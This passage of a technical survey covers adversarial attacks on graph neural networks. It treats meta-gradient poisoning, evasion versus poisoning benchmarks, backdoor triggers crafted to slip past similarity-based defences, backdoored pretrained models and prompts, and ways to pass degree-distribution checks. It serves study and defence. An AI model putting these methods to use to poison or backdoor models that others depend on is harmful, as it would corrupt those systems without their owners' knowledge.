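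This is the meta-gradient. Its first term is the effect of an edge on a model with fixed weights, which is all that matters in evasion. The second is the effect that the edge has by changing what the model learns. In the small example, the new edge at $q$ does nothing to $v$'s score, so for $v$ the first term is zero. The second is not, because $v$'s lead over the threshold shrinks at a rate of 0.5 as the edge's weight grows from 0. (Adding the whole edge shrinks it by 0.333, so here too the gradient misjudges a full edge.)

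Each round of the attack trains the surrogate on the current graph from new random weights, for 100 steps in most of the experiments. The attacker then computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes and reverses its sign for pairs that already have an edge, since those edges can only be deleted. The attacker adds or deletes the edge for the pair with the highest value, provided that no node loses its last edge and the degree distribution hardly changes. The rounds continue until the budget runs out. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the 7,981 edges allows 399 edits, which requires training the surrogate from scratch 399 times.

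### What it costs and what it achieves

For a graph with $N$ nodes, each round takes time proportional to $T \cdot N^2$. Memory has to hold a value for each of the $N^2$ node pairs, plus the weights from all $T$ steps. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes, so they also tried two shortcuts.

The cruder one, the first-order approximation, drops the second term of the meta-gradient. The other keeps the training run but treats the weights at each step as constants, and adds up the gradients along the way:

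$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_A \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\tilde{\theta}_t}(A)\big).$$

This needs no second derivatives and no stored history of weights, but it still involves all $N^2$ node pairs. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on graphs with 5% of the edges altered. DICE is a random baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to delete edges within classes and add edges between them.

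| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order approximation | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Summed gradients, training loss | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The first-order approximation achieves almost nothing, so the attack depends on its effect through the weights. Summing gradients recovers much of that effect on the two citation networks. On Pubmed, which is close to the limit of 20,000 nodes, Zügner and Günnemann could report only a summed-gradient version with 30 training steps. It raised the error from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%.

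The "48%" increase that the paper reports on Cora-ML is a rise in error from 16.6% to 24.5%, or about eight percentage points, after several hundred edits. Meta-Self raised the error to 17.0% with 1% of the edges altered and to 34.5% with 10%. On Citeseer, altering 5% was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that ignores the edges. An attacker who sees less of the graph does worse. When Zügner and Günnemann planned the edits on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and a budget of 10%, the GCN's error rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer it rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error.

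Later work has tried to reduce the computation such attacks need. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) relaxes the edges to continuous values and reports results close to or better than the best earlier attacks, with much less time and memory. *Disttack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) targets training spread over several machines. The attacker corrupts the data on one machine, looks only at the direct neighbours of the chosen nodes, and relies on the exchange of gradients to spread the damage to the other machines. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses the meta-gradient to attack models that predict missing edges instead of classifying nodes.

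### Damaged weights or a disturbed input

All the error rates in the table come from models that were trained on the altered graph and then tested on it, which is the usual procedure when the test nodes are already in the training graph. This procedure can't be used to distinguish poisoning from evasion. For example, the earlier evasion edit added an edge from $v$ to an unlabelled −1 node. After retraining, the threshold is still 0 and $v$'s score is −0.125, so an experimenter would record a successful poisoning attack even though the edit did not damage training. The edge at $q$, by contrast, has no effect on $v$ until someone retrains the model.

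Zügner and Günnemann separated the effect of poisoning on a GCN's weights from its effect on the graph used at test time. They altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained on the clean and poisoned graphs, and tested each set of weights on both. Weights from the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph gave only 52% on the clean graph and less than 50% on the poisoned one. Nearly all the damage was therefore in the weights. The two-point drop with clean weights is weak evidence about evasion in general, because the attacker had picked the edits for their effect on training.

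### Where the edits fall

Only labelled nodes enter the training loss, so a poisoning attacker has reason to edit the graph near them. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective* (2023), found that gradient-based poisoning attacks make nearly all their edits around the training nodes. *Dealing with the Unevenness* likewise reports that Metattack's edits are unevenly distributed over the graph. Li and colleagues explain the damage as a shift in data distribution, in which the edits make the neighbourhoods the model learns from unlike those it has to predict on, so the learned weights no longer suit the nodes being predicted.

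The comparison with DICE partly tests this. About 71% of Meta-Self's edits on Cora-ML added an edge between classes and 15% deleted one within a class, so 87% were the type DICE makes. Yet DICE did much less harm, even though it had all the true labels. The type of edge therefore cannot be the main reason for the difference, which leaves the choice of nodes. With 10% of the nodes labelled, an edge between two random nodes touches a labelled one only 19% of the time, so most of DICE's edits have little effect on training.

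Zügner and Günnemann looked for a pattern in the inserted edges by comparing them with ordinary ones on three measures: the degree of their endpoints, the distance between the endpoints before the insertion, and the number of shortest paths that run through the edge. They found only slight tendencies and left open why the edits do so much damage. None of these measures takes account of which nodes have labels, so all of them could miss a concentration of inserted edges around the training nodes.

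The concentration may have a less interesting explanation, at least for Meta-Train. An attack that maximises the loss on labelled nodes will tend to make its edits near them, whether or not those edits do the most damage to the test nodes. Meta-Self measures its loss on the unlabelled nodes, so a concentration there would be better evidence. An attack that had to make the same types of edits away from the labelled nodes would provide even better evidence. The crossed test on Cora-ML supports Li and colleagues, since edits that mainly disturbed the input could not have left clean weights at 83%. Their analysis is also supported by the faster attack and the self-training defence they built from it. They report that both outperform earlier methods and can handle graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. Self-training adds the model's own predictions to the training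 labels, which presumably reduces the influence of each original labelled node.

A targeted attack usually places its edits at or near the target, which in most experiments is an unlabelled test node. If the attack's success depends mainly on this placement, retraining the model on the edited graph should add little.

### One edit, before and after retraining

Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark in May 2026 that can be used to check this, because it scores each altered graph both before and after retraining. They report 453,461 experiments, counting each training of a model as one. Of these, 354,501 were used to choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, always on unaltered data.

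The study covers seven attacks, including the researchers' own simple baseline. The others are Nettack, PR-BCD, PGD, FGA (which uses a surrogate model's gradient to pick edges), SGA (which searches only a small subgraph around the target) and GOttack (which narrows the search by the structural role of nodes). The six datasets are the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the heterophilous graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, and ogbn-arxiv. For all but ogbn-arxiv, the researchers used five random data splits with three runs each. The budget ranged from one to five edits per target. The table shows the percentage of targets on Cora that changed to a wrong class after a single edit, for an undefended GCN and for GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

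| Attack | GCN, before retraining | GCN, after | GNNGuard, before retraining | GNNGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 |

The published attacks succeed on roughly three in ten targets against the GCN, and retraining raises that rate by 0.7 to 4.8 points. No attack gets much above 10% against GNNGuard. The standard deviations there are 2.6 to 6.5 points, so the order of the attacks in those two columns means little.

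Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is significantly more effective than evasion. Over the three citation networks and four undefended models, Nettack's average success rate with one edit rises from 27.8% under evasion to 32.5% under poisoning. The gain comes from Cora and Citeseer, however, and on Pubmed the rate falls slightly, from 31.0% to 30.1%. On ogbn-arxiv, which has over a million edges, SGA's success rates against the GCN are identical before and after retraining at all five budgets, from 36.7% with one edit to 58.7% with five. A few edits to a graph of that size cannot change the trained weights much, so the benchmark's poisoning results there are effectively evasion results.

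Some of the gain on the smaller graphs may come from chance differences between training runs rather than from the edits. Retraining can flip a node with a narrow margin, and the procedure doesn't include retraining on the unaltered graph for comparison. The results for RUNG, another defence, make this a serious possibility. On Squirrel, one edit by FGA flipped 1.9% of the targets before retraining and 20.5% after it, and one edge among 217,073 seems unlikely to damage the weights that badly.

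### Which nodes, and how simple an attack

The choice of targets matters more than retraining does. Most earlier studies chose their targets as the 2018 Nettack experiments did, by margin and at random. Ngo and colleagues targeted 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and ten chosen at random. Including degree lowered success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 on Pubmed. On the citation networks, attacks changed the classification of only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets, even without a defence.

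Under three strong attacks on Cora, undefended models misclassified 88% of nodes with one edge, 61% of those with five and 6% of those with fourteen. The small model predicts this pattern when, as here, the attack budget does not grow with the degree. The ranking of attacks also depends on the type of graph. With one edit on Squirrel, before retraining, PR-BCD flipped the GCN's predictions for 69.9% of targets and Nettack for 1.9%.

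The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no surrogate and no gradients. It decides at random whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add an edge, it connects the target to the highest-degree node in a random sample. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose own neighbourhood has the largest total of feature values. L¹D-RND ranked last against undefended models on the citation networks, which makes sense for a GCN, because a GCN gives a high-degree neighbour little weight in the target's average. Against defended models there, however, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 settings before retraining and in 18 of 45 after it.

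Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt how much the more elaborate attacks improve on simpler ones. But those attacks optimised their edits against an undefended surrogate, so the result may only show that such edits transfer poorly to a defended model. An attacker who knew the defence could optimise against it directly. Ngo and colleagues tried that only with PR-BCD, where it made little difference, and did not study attacks built to defeat a particular defence.

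The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues leaves out Metattack, its largest omission on poisoning. All seven attacks target single nodes, and the poisoned graphs are the same ones used for evasion, so the benchmark does not measure how well an attack works when it is designed to account for retraining. On ogbn-arxiv, only three attacks and two models finished within the 120-hour limit. The benchmark also leaves out graphs that change over time, robustness guarantees, and the effect of different initial weights. Its success rate counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not reflect accuracy lost by adding a defence. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge, and all attacks had a 0% success rate because a model that no longer uses the edges cannot be misled by them.

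## Backdoors in graph neural networks

An untargeted poisoning attack lowers overall accuracy, so the model's owner can notice it by testing the retrained model on held-out data. A successful backdoor makes the model assign triggered inputs to the target class, but the model classifies all other inputs as it would have after clean training, so the same test doesn't reveal the attack.

### The objective and the two measures

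For node classification, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, write the attack as a two-level problem, much like Metattack's. The attacker picks a set $V_P$ of training nodes, attaches a trigger $g_v$ to each, and gives them the label of the target class $y_t$. The owner then trains on the result:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_v), y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_v \oplus g_v), y_t\big).$$

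Here $V_L$ is the set of honestly labelled nodes, $G_v$ is the part of the graph on which the prediction for $v$ depends, and $G_v \oplus g_v$ is the same part with the trigger attached. The first sum keeps ordinary predictions accurate. The second teaches the model to connect the trigger with the target class, and the owner minimises it without knowing that it is there. The attacker's own problem is

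$$\min_{V_P,\, g} \sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(G_v \oplus g_v), y_t\big),$$

with limits on the number of poisoned nodes and on the size of each trigger. $V_U$ contains the unlabelled training nodes, which stand in for test nodes that the attacker cannot see yet. In graph classification, whole graphs take the place of the nodes.

Each condition has its own measure. The attack success rate (ASR) is

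$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test cases that the model assigns to } y_t}{\text{all triggered test cases}},$$

ideally counted only over cases whose true class is not $y_t$, since the others need no attack. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on unaltered test cases, and it should be close to the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

### A trigger in the small model

To give the small averaging model room for a backdoor, let every node have a second feature $z$, which is zero on all clean nodes. The score becomes

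$$s(v) = \text{mean}(x) + w \cdot \text{mean}(z),$$

where both means run over $v$ and its neighbours and $w$ is a trainable weight. Node $v$ still has the value 0.5 and neighbours at +1 and −1, so its score is 0.167. The attacker now attaches a trigger node with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$. The mean of $x$ falls to $0.5/4 = 0.125$ and the mean of $z$ rises to 0.25. If $w = 0$, the score is 0.125 and $v$ remains in the positive class. If poisoning has taught the model $w = -1$, the score is $0.125 - 0.25 = -0.125$ and the prediction flips.

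A node without a trigger has a mean $z$ of zero, so its score is the same for every value of $w$. A test set without triggers therefore gives the same accuracy whether $w$ is 0 or −1, and the owner learns nothing about the backdoor from it.

The earlier evasion edit, an edge to a −1 node, also brought $v$ to −0.125, but it did so on a clean model. The trigger node adds nothing to the sum of the $x$ values, so on a clean model it can shrink a score but never change its sign, however many copies the attacker attaches. It can change the sign only because of the weight $w$ learned in training. Unlike the evasion attacker, the backdoor attacker can also use training to strengthen the effect of each trigger node. The node with ten neighbours, whose $x$ values sum to 2.5, would need three trigger nodes at $w = -1$, but only one if training had pushed $w$ below −2.5.

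Training does push $w$ in that direction. Suppose that the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, so that $P(\text{positive}) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. One step of gradient descent on a poisoned node with the label "negative" then changes $w$ by

$$-\alpha \cdot P(\text{positive}) \cdot \text{mean}(z),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Clean nodes contribute nothing to this update because their mean $z$ is zero, so no clean example ever pulls $w$ back. A few poisoned nodes can be enough for this reason. In a real GNN the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, and clean examples do offer some resistance.

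### Fixed subgraphs as triggers

Two papers from June 2020 each describe their attack as the first backdoor attack on GNNs. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduces the simpler one, usually called SBA (subgraph backdoor attack), which applies to graph classification. The attacker generates one random subgraph, the trigger, with a chosen number of nodes and density (the share of node pairs joined by an edge). To insert the trigger into a graph, the attacker picks the same number of existing nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger. The attacker does this in a small share of the training graphs, relabels them as the target class, and later inserts the trigger into test graphs in the same way.

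By default, the trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph and a density of 0.8, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs. In the Twitter data, each graph consists of a user and the accounts around that user, and the task is to spot fake users. The default trigger for this data had 13 nodes and about 62 edges, and the attacker poisoned 49 of the 987 training graphs. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with one or both of its halves missing. The table gives the percentage of test graphs from other classes that the model assigned to the target class.

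| Where the attacker inserts the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| Training graphs only | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| Test graphs only | 51 | 24 | 52 |
| Both | 78 | 82 | 75 |

The clean model already misclassifies 40% of the relevant Bitcoin graphs as the target class, so the backdoor does not account for all of the 78%. The random trigger also affects a clean model more than the trigger node did in the small example. On COLLAB, a collection of scientific collaboration networks, inserting the trigger only into test graphs raises the rate from 25% to 52%, which is evasion by a crude random edit. Poisoning the training data as well adds 23 percentage points on COLLAB, 27 on Bitcoin and 58 on Twitter. Most later papers report only the equivalent of the bottom row. The second condition held fairly well, with accuracy on clean Twitter graphs falling from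 71% to 69%.

The model may have learned to recognise an unusually dense patch rather than a particular subgraph. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random trigger for every poisoned and every test graph on Twitter, the ASR was 81%, against 82% with one fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers resemble one another and may even have the same structure. But random graphs with 13 nodes and about 62 edges will rarely be identical, so density seems a more likely explanation, especially as each node's only feature was its degree. Two of their other results are consistent with this. Inserting the trigger at nodes that were already densely connected cut the ASR on Twitter to 28%. In another test, a sparser trigger worked less well in graphs of its own density than in slightly sparser or denser ones.

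Trigger placement matters, so later work optimises it. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) chooses nodes using GNNExplainer rather than at random. GNNExplainer estimates how much each part of a graph contributes to a prediction.

### Triggers fitted to each input

The other paper of June 2020, *Graph Backdoor* by Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), introduces GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), which generates a different trigger for each input. Its threat model differs too. The attacker does not plant training examples but publishes a pretrained GNN, $f_\theta$, with the backdoor already inside. A user downloads it, adds a classifier $h$ and trains the combination further on a task of their own. The two conditions become

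$$h \circ f_\theta\big(m(G; g_t)\big) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad h \circ f_\theta(G) = h \circ f_{\theta_0}(G),$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original pretrained model and $m(G; g_t)$ is the graph $G$ with the trigger $g_t$ mixed in.

The attacker does not know the classifier $h$, so Xi and colleagues state both aims in terms of the representations that $f_\theta$ produces. One loss pulls the representations of triggered graphs towards those of ordinary graphs from the target class, so any reasonable classifier that uses them should assign triggered graphs to that class. The other loss keeps the representations of clean graphs close to those from the original model. The method alternates between updating the model and updating a trigger generator, a small network that takes the part of the graph to be replaced and outputs new edges and features for it. To choose where to insert the trigger,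 the method searches for the subgraph that needs the fewest edge changes to become the trigger.

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler versions that use the same trigger for every input. One uses a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes is connected, and the other uses a subgraph with optimised edges and features. In the graph-level tests, the attacker had 1% of the data for the user's task, and the user retrained the whole model. The table shows the ASR in percent. AIDS and Toxicant are collections of molecules, and the ChEMBL model is a publicly available GNN pretrained on 456,000 molecules.

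| Task | Same complete subgraph | Same optimised subgraph | Fitted to each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs: Toxicant model, used on AIDS | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| Graphs: AIDS model, used on Toxicant | 80.2 | 85.5 | 99.8 |
| Graphs: ChEMBL model, used on AIDS | 92.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Graphs: ChEMBL model, used on Toxicant | 83.5 | 86.0 | 96.4 |
| Nodes: Bitcoin transactions | 52.1 | 68.6 | 89.7 |
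| Nodes: Facebook pages | 42.6 | 59.6 | 69.1 |

GTA lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points in the graph-level tests, 0.9 on the Bitcoin nodes and 2.4 on the Facebook nodes. The backdoor remained after retraining, which a cautious user might expect to remove it.

Fitting the trigger to its surroundings matters most for node-level attacks. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the single large graph, and they suggest that the Facebook rate is lower because the features there can only be 0 or 1. The node-level attack is also harder than its name suggests, because the attacker replaces a subgraph with the trigger and wants the model to assign every unlabelled node within $K$ steps of it to the target class, where $K$ is the number of layers. The ASR apparently counts all of those nodes, including any that already belonged to the target class. That class makes up 27%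 of the Bitcoin graph and 10% of the Facebook graph, so the attack's true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the rates in the table.

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) describes an attack on graph classification whose trigger is a set of individual edge changes rather than an inserted subgraph. The changes are chosen separately for each graph using a gradient-based score, so triggered graphs share no pattern that an inspector could look for. The paper reports that these triggers transfer to GCNs, graph attention networks and a third common architecture.

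### Choosing whom to poison, and blending in

In node classification, the attacker usually attaches new nodes to existing ones, which Dai and colleagues compare to linking fake accounts to a user. They also point out that an evasion attacker has to work out new edits for each target, whereas a backdoor attacker optimises once and can then generate triggers for nodes that did not exist at the time.

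The attack can still require a lot of poison. On ogbn-arxiv, Dai and colleagues found that GTA reached an ASR of 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes and needed 2,400 to reach 94.8%. They put part of this down to the random choice of nodes, since several poisoned nodes from one tight cluster teach the model much the same thing. Their own attack, UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack), therefore chooses its nodes. The attacker trains a GCN on the clean labels, sorts the nodes of each non-target class into clusters by their representations, and rates node $i$ in cluster $k$ by

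$$m(v_i) = \lVert h_i - h_c^k \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the node's representation and $h_c^k$ is the cluster's centre. The best candidates are typical of their cluster and have few edges, so that the false label does little harm to neighbours and clean accuracy holds up. (The paper has the attacker take the highest values of $m$, which must be a slip, because typical nodes with few edges have the lowest.)

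UGBA's other new element is a constraint on the triggers. A generator reads the features of the node under attack and produces a trigger of up to three nodes, with features and edges. During its training, a penalty applies to every edge that touches the trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k)} \max\big(0,\; T - \text{sim}(j,k)\big).$$

The inner sum runs over the edges inside the trigger of $v$ and the edge that attaches it to $v$, sim is the cosine similarity between the features of an edge's two end nodes, and $T$ is a threshold. An edge adds nothing to the penalty once this similarity reaches $T$. The penalty counters a simple defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, which usually breaks GTA's triggers.

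Dai and colleagues tested the attacks on nodes absent from the training graph. Each result in the table shows ASR / clean accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 runs with three GNN architectures. The SBA column shows the stronger of two versions adapted to nodes.

| Dataset and poisoned nodes | Accuracy without attack | SBA | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 10 | 83.1 | 42.5 / 84.8 | 90.3 / 82.9 | 97.0 / 83.9 |
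| Pubmed, 40 | 84.9 | 32.0 / 84.9 | 86.6 / 85.1 | 92.3 / 85.1 |
| Flickr, 80 | 46.4 | 0.0 / 47.1 | 88.6 / 45.7 | 97.4 / 46.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv, 160 | 65.5 | 11.3 / 65.4 | 75.0 / 65.5 | 96.6 / 64.1 |

Clean accuracy barely changes, and UGBA's largest drop is 1.4 points, on ogbn-arxiv. The 160 poisoned nodes there are fewer than one in a thousand, but that figure understates the scale of the attack. Only about a tenth of the nodes had labels, and the attacker poisons unlabelled nodes and supplies labels for them. Relative to the labels the owner trains on, the share is about 1% on ogbn-arxiv and about 4% on Cora. The comparison also omits results for nodes without a trigger, so it is unclear how much of SBA's 32% on Pubmed, which has three classes, is due to the attack.

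When Dai and colleagues replaced the chosen nodes with random ones, the ASR fell and varied more between runs. Removing the similarity penalty weakened the attack mainly when the owner deleted edges between dissimilar nodes. The penalty seems to work as intended. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), Pan and colleagues measured how similar nodes are to the average of their neighbours. On ogbn-arxiv, the value was 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes and −0.10 for GTA's. The nodes to which UGBA had attached triggers scored only 0.71, however, so the attack hides its triggers better than the nodes they are attached to. A later attack, DPGBA, tries to make triggers match the overall distribution of the data instead.

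Dai and colleagues also compared UGBA with two node injection attacks, which are pure evasion attacks. Against three models with some form of protection, on Flickr and ogbn-arxiv, UGBA succeeded on 94% to 99.9% of targets and the injection attacks on 42% to 79%. The comparison is uneven because UGBA's attacker can also corrupt the training data, but it gives an idea of how much that access helps.

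### Backdoors with correct labels

All of these data-poisoning attacks leave falsely labeled examples in the training data, which an owner who rechecks the labels may find. A clean-label backdoor avoids this by poisoning only examples that already belong to the target class. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits Xu and Picek (2022) with showing that this works in graph classification, and presents its own attack, CGBA, as the first for node classification. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) lists another, PerCBA, from 2023.

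The small model shows why correct labels make the attacker's task harder. Each training step moves $w$ in proportion to $P(\text{positive})$, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. For a positive node with a false "negative" label and a score of +1, that probability is 0.73. For a truly negative node with a score of −1, it is only 0.27, because $x$ already predicts the label and $z$ adds little. A negative node with a score of −0.1 gives 0.48, so the attacker can recover much of the lost effect by poisoning nodes that the model classifies with low confidence.

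CGBA chooses its nodes in this way. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN and selects the target-class nodes with the lowest

$$P(y_t \mid v) + \beta \cdot \deg(v),$$

which favours uncertain nodes with few edges. An explanation tool then finds the features that matter most to the surrogate, averaged over these nodes, and the attacker overwrites those features with a single fixed pattern. Two penalties keep each altered node similar to its neighbours and to its former self. Xia and colleagues report an ASR of 96.94% on Pubmed with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Against GraphSAGE, a GNN that learns from samples of each node's neighbours, they report 100%, with clean accuracy falling by no more than 0.5%. They gave the model labels for 70% of the nodes, far more than in the UGBA experiments, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

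### Triggers made only of features

CGBA also shows that a trigger need not contain any nodes or edges. In the small model, the attacker can set $v$'s own $z$ to 1 instead of attaching a node. With $w = -1$, $v$'s score becomes $(0.5 - 1)/3 = -0.167$, and the adjacency matrix is unchanged. The change also affects $v$'s neighbours. For example, if the +1 neighbour has no other edges, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.25, because its average now includes $v$'s new feature.

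Besides the leak, averaging also weakens the trigger at $v$ itself. According to Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, early feature triggers for nodes worked less well because they ignored this. Their attack, ABARC, has two forms. For graph classification, it picks nodes at random in each graph and changes their features but not their edges. The new values must stay within the range and type found in the data, so a count, for instance, cannot become a fraction. For node classification, it changes the target node's most important features and also removes some of its edges. In the small model, removing all of $v$'s edges would give it a score of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, three times as far below zero as before. Removing edges means that this form changes the graph's structure, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge in their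 comparison of attacks.

Pan and colleagues describe SPEAR, a recent node-level attack that keeps every edge in place and writes its trigger into node features. A defence designed for subgraph triggers had cut the attack success rate (ASR) of earlier attacks to below 15%, but SPEAR's ASR stayed above 60% on every dataset and above 89% on most. The trigger can still leave a trace by making poisoned nodes less similar to their neighbours. On ogbn-arxiv, this similarity averaged 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for poisoned ones, but on Flickr the averages were 0.32 and 0.31.

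### Pretrained models and prompts

GTA's attacker relied on users who download models instead of training their own, and more recent ways of building graph models depend even more on shared components. In contrastive learning, a GNN learns without labels by producing similar representations for altered copies of the same data. In graph prompt learning, the user adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training only a prompt, which is a small set of numbers or an extra subgraph added to the input. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* lists existing attacks on each. GCBA targets contrastive learning. CrossBA poisons the pretrained model before a prompt is trained for it, while TGPA attacks the prompt stage without changing the pretrained model.

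An attacker who can only poison public data does not know which of these methods a user will choose, and the choice can greatly affect the attack's success rate. The same paper used Pubmed to test triggers designed for ordinary supervised training. UGBA's ASR was 92.5% against a supervised graph attention network but 38.2% against GraphPrompt, a prompt-learning method. For GTA the rate fell from 88.1% to 21.3%, and for DPGBA from 92.6% to 19.6%. With three classes, a model that guessed at random would choose the target class a third of the time, so none of the attacks can be said to have worked against GraphPrompt. However, GraphPrompt's accuracy on clean data was only 43.3%, so it may have failed to learn the backdoor partly because it learned little at all.

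CP-GBA, the paper's proposed attack, takes real subgraphs around nodes of the target class and condenses them into a small set of representative triggers. It then optimises these triggers together with prompts, on the theory that what makes a prompt useful across tasks also makes a trigger effective across training methods. The attacker gives each node the trigger most similar to that node. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier attacks under all three kinds of learning.

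Graph foundation models are large pretrained models meant to serve many graph tasks, and some combine a GNN with a language model that reads text attached to the nodes. The system converts this text into features automatically, so an attacker can edit the words but cannot set the feature values directly. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* reports that the GTA and UGBA attacks lose most of their effect on one such model, GraphCLIP, when they can change only the graph structure. The paper's own attack therefore pairs a small structural trigger with a change in the wording of the target node's text, and trains a prompt that responds to the two together. The structural trigger can be as small as one node, with text taken from an existing pool so that it does not stand out.

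The attacker in this scenario publishes the finished prompt for others to download. The pretrained model stays frozen and can come from a trusted source, so checking its origin or weights would not reveal the backdoor. The experiments assume that the attacker knows a great deal, including the labelled tuning data and the texts of the nodes that the user will later classify. A publisher who tunes the prompt would have the tuning data, but it is a much stronger assumption that they also know a stranger's future inputs.

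## What makes a change to a graph unnoticeable

A change to a photograph is unnoticeable if people cannot see it. Zügner and colleagues give two reasons why graphs cannot be checked this way. The smallest change to a graph's structure is a whole edge, while an attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. And nobody can tell whether a graph of several thousand nodes is genuine by looking at a drawing of it. Each study therefore has to choose a measurement and a limit, so the same attack can count as unnoticeable in one study but not in another.

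### A cap on the number of edits

Many studies rely on the budget alone to keep changes unnoticeable. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that most nodes in real graphs have few edges, so even a small budget can cut many of them off from all their original neighbours. In the small averaging model, four edits can delete both of $v$'s edges and connect it to two other nodes. A budget for the whole graph doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker can put the edits anywhere. On Cora, a budget of 5% of the 5,278 edges allows 263 edits.

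### Degree distributions and feature combinations

Nettack adds two tests to its budget. One concerns degrees, which in many real networks roughly follow a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + \frac{r}{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \ln\big(d_i / (d_{\min} - 0.5)\big)},$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_r$ are the degrees of the $r$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ edges. Call this list of degrees $\mathcal{D}_G$. They fit one exponent to the original graph $G$, one to the altered graph $G'$ and one to both lists pooled, and compute

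$$\Lambda = 2\,l(\mathcal{D}_G) + 2\,l(\mathcal{D}_{G'}) - 2\,l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{pooled}}).$$

Here $l$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of a list of degrees under the fitted law. $\Lambda$ is close to zero when a single exponent describes both graphs as well as two separate exponents do. Nettack rejects any edit that would bring $\Lambda$ to 0.004 or more.

For two independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ exceeds 0.004 in 95% of cases. Zügner and colleagues set the threshold this low because they wanted few manipulated graphs to pass, and they accepted many false alarms in return. The test is less strict than the 95% suggests, because an altered graph is not an independent sample. It shares nearly all its degrees with the original, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and grows only as the exponent changes. Other studies are more lenient. *Community Concealment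 from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its edits pass the same test at the conventional level of $p > 0.05$, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.84, nearly a thousand times as high.

An attacker can also keep $\Lambda$ at exactly zero. Suppose $v$ has an edge to a +1 node $a$, and two −1 nodes, $m$ and $b$, share an edge. The attacker replaces these two edges with $v$–$m$ and $a$–$b$. All four nodes keep their degrees, but $v$ now has two −1 neighbours and its score falls from 0.167 to $(0.5 - 1 - 1)/3 = -0.5$. Gosch and colleagues point out that enough such swaps turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one with the same degree distribution. *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on graphs with several types of edge, pairs every deletion at a target with an addition of the same type for this reason.

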